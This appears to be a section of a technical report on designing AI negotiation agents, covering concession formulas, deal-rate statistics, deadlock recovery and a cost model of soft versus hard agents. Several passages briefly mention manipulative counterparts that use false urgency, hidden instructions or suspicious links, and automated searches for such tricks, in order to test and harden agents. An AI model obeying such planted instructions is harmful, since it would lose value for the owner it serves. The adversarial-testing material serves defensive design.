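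Against an ordinary seller, training raised the buyer's deal rate from 73.4% to 92.0% and its share of the surplus per deal from 24% to 84%. Offers above the budget fell from 10.35% to 0.10%. In one test with a budget of $56, the untrained buyer opened at $50 and paid the full $56 on its next turn. The trained buyer opened at $10 and paid $30.

An agent can therefore learn both to get better terms and to close more deals, at least against the kind of seller it trained with. Part of the rise in deals, possibly up to about half, came from obeying the budget, since each offer above it had ended a negotiation. Liu and colleagues didn't train a version without the penalty, so the penalty's effect is unknown.

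A temporary fall in the deal rate may be a normal part of this kind of training. In *Learning to Sell* (2026), a seller that bargained with three buyers began rejecting low opening offers and lost deals as a result. Its deal rate recovered once it learned to make good counteroffers.

A lasting fall in an agent's deal rate isn't always a loss for its user. *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (2026) trained small models to put their user's interests ahead of reaching agreement. When scheduling meetings, the trained agent booked one only 74% of the time, but the share of outcomes that were the best possible for its user rose from 16% to 38%, and the share worth nothing fell from 63% to 35%.

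### Concession schedules

A developer can also leave the model alone and control its concessions with a formula. The agent opens far from its limit and moves towards it as time runs out. For a buyer, a common version is:

offer in round t = lowest price + (t/T)^(1/β) × (target − lowest price)

T is the number of rounds. If β is below 1, the agent concedes late, which negotiation researchers call a Boulware strategy. If β is above 1, it concedes early, which they call a Conceder strategy.

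Suppose a freight broker has ten rounds, a lowest price of $1,800 and a target of $2,100:

| Round | Firm (β = 0.6) | Steady (β = 1) | Quick (β = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | $1,894 | $1,950 | $2,012 |
| 8 | $2,007 | $2,040 | $2,068 |
| 10 | $2,100 | $2,100 | $2,100 |

Nguyen and colleagues tested these three schedules and two other rules against simulated carriers, running 21,000 negotiations with each. The reciprocal rule matched the dollar amount of the carrier's last concession. The adaptive rule, their own method, conceded quickly when the gap between the lowest price and the target was narrow and slowly when it was wide. In the table, savings are the broker's share of the zone of possible agreement, and the last column is the product of the first two.

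| Rule | Agreement rate | Savings per deal | Savings overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm | 66.0% | 72.2% | 47.7% |
| Steady | 68.4% | 69.1% | 47.3% |
| Quick | 72.3% | 63.6% | 46.0% |
| Reciprocal | 66.5% | 69.5% | 46.2% |
| Adaptive | 65.1% | 69.0% | 44.9% |

The firm schedule earned the broker the most, while the quick one closed the most deals. Switching from quick to firm would raise the broker's overall savings by only 1.7 points of the zone, but the carriers would lose about 8 points. A broker that cares at all about keeping its carriers would probably choose the quick schedule.

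The adaptive rule had the lowest agreement rate of the five. When the gap was narrow, it closed 68.4% of negotiations, while the quick schedule closed about 72% at every width. This contradicts Nguyen and colleagues' conclusion that the adaptive rule closed the most deals when the gap was narrow. The rule's advantage is that it never withdraws an offer, whereas the quick schedule did so about once in every four negotiations. Real carriers might leave when an offer is withdrawn, but the simulated ones had no rule for leaving, so the results may overstate how well the fixed schedules perform.

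The researchers also made the adaptive rule firmer or softer by changing a single constant. Firmer settings lost many deals but made almost no difference to the owner. Across the range they tested, the agreement rate varied from 57.5% to 67.3%, while the broker's overall savings stayed between 43% and 45%.

An agent can also lose deals if its schedule ends short of its true limit. In the example, the zone runs up to $2,400, and hardliners demand 60% of it by round 8, which means an offer of $2,160. A schedule with a target of $2,100 can't reach that price unless the target rises. The firm and steady schedules closed no deals with hardliners, and the quick one closed 10.8%. A schedule that ends at the true limit, like the one in de Avila-Armenta and colleagues' freight market, avoids this problem if the other side stays until the end.

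A carrier can exploit a schedule by waiting. The adaptive broker saved 81% of the zone in deals with cooperative carriers, but only 67% with carriers that barely moved until round 7. False urgency and hidden instructions can't change the price, though, because the formula never reads the carrier's messages. For the same reason, an honest carrier can't influence the price by explaining its costs.

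The best concession schedule depends on the counterpart. In *TERMS-Bench*, Zhang and colleagues included three simple agents that gave up 1%, 10% or 30% of the remaining distance to their limit with each offer. The quickest to concede did best, closing 99.9% of the good deals and capturing 39% of the surplus, compared with 94.5% and 29% for the middle agent and 92.2% and 27% for the slowest. The strongest language models captured almost 70% of the surplus.

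### Conceding only in return

An agent that follows a fixed schedule concedes even if the other side doesn't move. An agent that concedes only in return for a concession avoids this, but two such agents can wait for each other forever. Nguyen and colleagues therefore used a generous reciprocal rule, under which a broker had a 30% chance of giving up 15% of its remaining room to concede even if the carrier had hardly moved.

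If two agents both follow this rule, the chance that at least one of them moves in a given round is 1 − 0.7², or 51%. They are therefore unlikely to go many rounds without either one moving, although several small moves may still not close the gap.

The generous rule closed 26.1% of negotiations with hardliners, the most of the five rules. But it closed only 6.5% with carriers that opened very high, dropped once and then conceded 2% a round, because it copied their small concessions. The quick schedule closed 50.8% of negotiations with those carriers.

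Language models playing the same roles were less extreme than the scripts. When GPT-OSS-20B played the carriers, the adaptive broker reached a deal with 52.9% of hardliners, compared with 4.4% of scripted hardliners in the same set of tests, and its overall deal rate rose from 64.4% to 75.8%. A rule that looks too firm against scripted opponents may therefore do better against real AI agents. The reverse can also happen, since carriers that wait for the deadline always agreed when scripted but agreed only 71.6% of the time when the model played them.

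### Getting out of a deadlock

Neither kind of rule helps if the other side raises its demands as fast as the agent concedes, as in the road negotiation that Zhou and colleagues published. The agent then has to detect that it is stuck and try something else.

*Constitutional Gating and Deterministic Recovery for Multi-Agent LLM Negotiation* (Nakatsu and Wang, 2026) tested a system meant to be hard to exploit and still close good deals. A team of Gemini 2.5 Pro agents tried to get a meeting with a simulated investment executive. Fixed word-matching rules decided whether the executive agreed, and Claude Haiku 4.5 only worded the executive's replies. The agents were selling a research service and did not haggle over its price.

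The researchers ran six configurations five times each in October 2026. In the first scenario, the executive rejected any message that didn't offer extra capacity to overworked analysts. In the second, the executive demanded that the agents handle a legal document through a suspicious link, which their rules prohibited.

| Scenario | Configuration | Meetings won |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated rejection | Agents alone | 0 of 5 |
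| Repeated rejection | With written sales rules and an agent that sets strategy | 1 of 5 |
| Repeated rejection | With a reviewing agent and a format check as well | 2 of 5 |
| Forbidden demand | No recovery | 0 of 5 |
| Forbidden demand | Reset, then a message written by the model | 5 of 5 |
| Forbidden demand | Reset, then a fixed message | 5 of 5 |

Only the forbidden demand triggered a recovery, in which the software erased the agents' record of the conversation and sent a new message. Repeated rejections ended the run after four messages, and all three meetings in that scenario came from the first message.

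Thirty runs can reveal only very large differences. With five successes out of five, the true success rate could be as low as 57%, and with none out of five it could be as high as 43%. The difference between no recovery and the fixed message is still unlikely to be chance. If the message made no difference, all five successes would fall in one group and all five failures in the other in only 2 of 252 possible arrangements, or 0.8% of the time. But one success out of five is too close to two out of five to show whether the reviewing agent helped.

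The experiment's design limits the conclusions more than the number of runs does. Runs without recovery ended as soon as the software detected the deadlock, so those agents could not send another message. The researchers had also written the fixed message to satisfy the executive's acceptance rule. That rule depended only on the message, so the same text would have secured the meeting without a reset.

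In the fifth configuration, all five of the model's messages failed an automatic check, so the software sent the fixed message instead and the model's own messages went untested. A reviewing model had approved four of the five. The check was stricter than the executive's rule, so some of the rejected messages might have worked. But the reviewing model missed requirements that a few lines of code caught, which is a reason to enforce price limits in code as well.

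For price negotiations, a deadlock detector should track whether the gap between the two sides' offers is narrowing. A check for movement alone would have missed the deadlock in the road negotiation. If the gap hasn't narrowed for two or three rounds, the agent could propose a different package or make a final offer within its limit, though these experiments didn't test this approach. In earlier experiments, two changes raised agreement without loosening limits. One showed a proposer which parties gain from each plan, and the other told proposers to treat a saboteur's vote as lost.

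### A test that shows the trade-off

None of these experiments tested one design against honest, manipulative and equally hardened counterparts. A developer needs all three, because each can expose a different failure. Each counterpart should also appear in both feasible and infeasible cases:

| Counterpart | Feasible cases | Infeasible cases |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | Good deals missed | Bad deals and wasted rounds |
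| Manipulative | Losses to false claims | Bad deals made under pressure |
| Equally hardened | Standoffs and delay | Bad deals made to end a standoff |

Some honest counterparts should have real deadlines and unusual requests, or an agent that refuses anything suspicious would look better than it is. The manipulative counterparts should adapt to each design, for example through automated search like that used by Wang and colleagues, because a hard agent may be vulnerable to different tricks than a soft one. The hardened counterparts can include a copy of the agent itself and other firm designs.

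Developers should test every design on the same items and reservation prices, which usually reduces the number of cases needed to detect a difference between designs. With independent runs, a developer would need about 700 feasible cases per design to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the deal rate from 90% to 85%.

The developer can then plot each design with losses to manipulation on one axis and the share of good deals closed on the other, and drop any design that does worse than another on both measures. The best choice among the rest depends on how often the agent will meet each kind of counterpart and how much each error costs.

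### A soft, a medium and a hard agent

This invented example compares three agent designs. Every good deal has a surplus of $20, and a successful manipulation costs the owner $40. All three designs correctly walk away when no deal is feasible, so the example leaves those cases out.

| | Soft | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good deals closed with honest counterparts | 98% | 94% | 80% |
| Share of surplus in those deals | 40% | 50% | 65% |
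| Good deals closed with hardened counterparts | 90% | 75% | 30% |
| Share of surplus in those deals | 25% | 40% | 50% |
| Manipulations that succeed | 40% | 10% | 2% |

With an honest counterpart, the hard agent earns its owner an average of $10.40 (0.80 × 0.65 × $20), compared with $9.40 for the medium agent and $7.84 for the soft one. With a hardened counterpart, the medium agent earns $6.00, the soft one $4.50 and the hard one $3.00. Each meeting with a manipulator costs the soft agent an average of $16.00, the medium agent $4.00 and the hard agent $0.80.

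Suppose 80% of counterparts are honest, 15% hardened and 5% manipulative. With the honest and hardened counterparts, the soft agent closes about 97% of its good deals, the medium agent 91% and the hard agent 72%. On the plot, moving from soft to medium loses 6 percentage points of good deals and saves $12.00 per manipulator, while moving from medium to hard loses another 19 points and saves only $3.20 more.

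The next table shows the average gain per negotiation in three markets. The joint gain includes what honest and hardened counterparts earn, but not what manipulators take.

| Honest / hardened / manipulative | Owner's gain: soft | Owner's gain: medium | Owner's gain: hard | Joint gain: soft | Joint gain: medium | Joint gain: hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% / 15% / 5% | $6.15 | $8.22 | **$8.73** | **$17.58** | $17.09 | $13.66 |
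| 50% / 45% / 5% | $5.15 | **$7.20** | $6.51 | **$17.10** | $15.95 | $10.66 |
| 30% / 50% / 20% | $1.40 | **$5.02** | $4.46 | $11.68 | **$12.34** | $7.64 |

In the mostly honest market, the owner does best with the hard agent because it gets better prices. It loses many deals, but the other side bears most of the loss. The joint gain is highest with the soft agent, which almost always closes. When half of the counterparts are hardened and a fifth are manipulative, the medium agent is best by both measures.

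If 5% of counterparts are manipulative, the owner should switch from hard to medium once more than about 28% are hardened. At a share x, the hard agent's advantage is:

1.00 × (0.95 − x) − 3.00x + 3.20 × 0.05 = 1.11 − 4x

This reaches zero at x = 0.28. As in the earlier game of chicken, hardening pays only while few others have done it.

The size of each loss also matters. If a successful manipulation cost $200 instead of $40, the medium agent would produce the highest joint gain in the mostly honest market, at $16.29, compared with $14.38 for the soft agent. The owner would still prefer the hard agent.

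An owner who can't estimate the mix gives up little by choosing the medium agent. In these three markets, the medium agent earns at most $0.51 less than the best choice, while the hard agent can earn $0.69 less and the soft agent more than $3 less.

Regular trading partners may also have a reason to pay the owner to use a softer agent. In the mostly honest market, replacing the hard agent with the medium one costs the owner $0.51 per negotiation and earns honest and hardened counterparts an average of $3.94 more. A supplier that bargains with the same company every month could offer it a small rebate for making the change, which would leave both better off.
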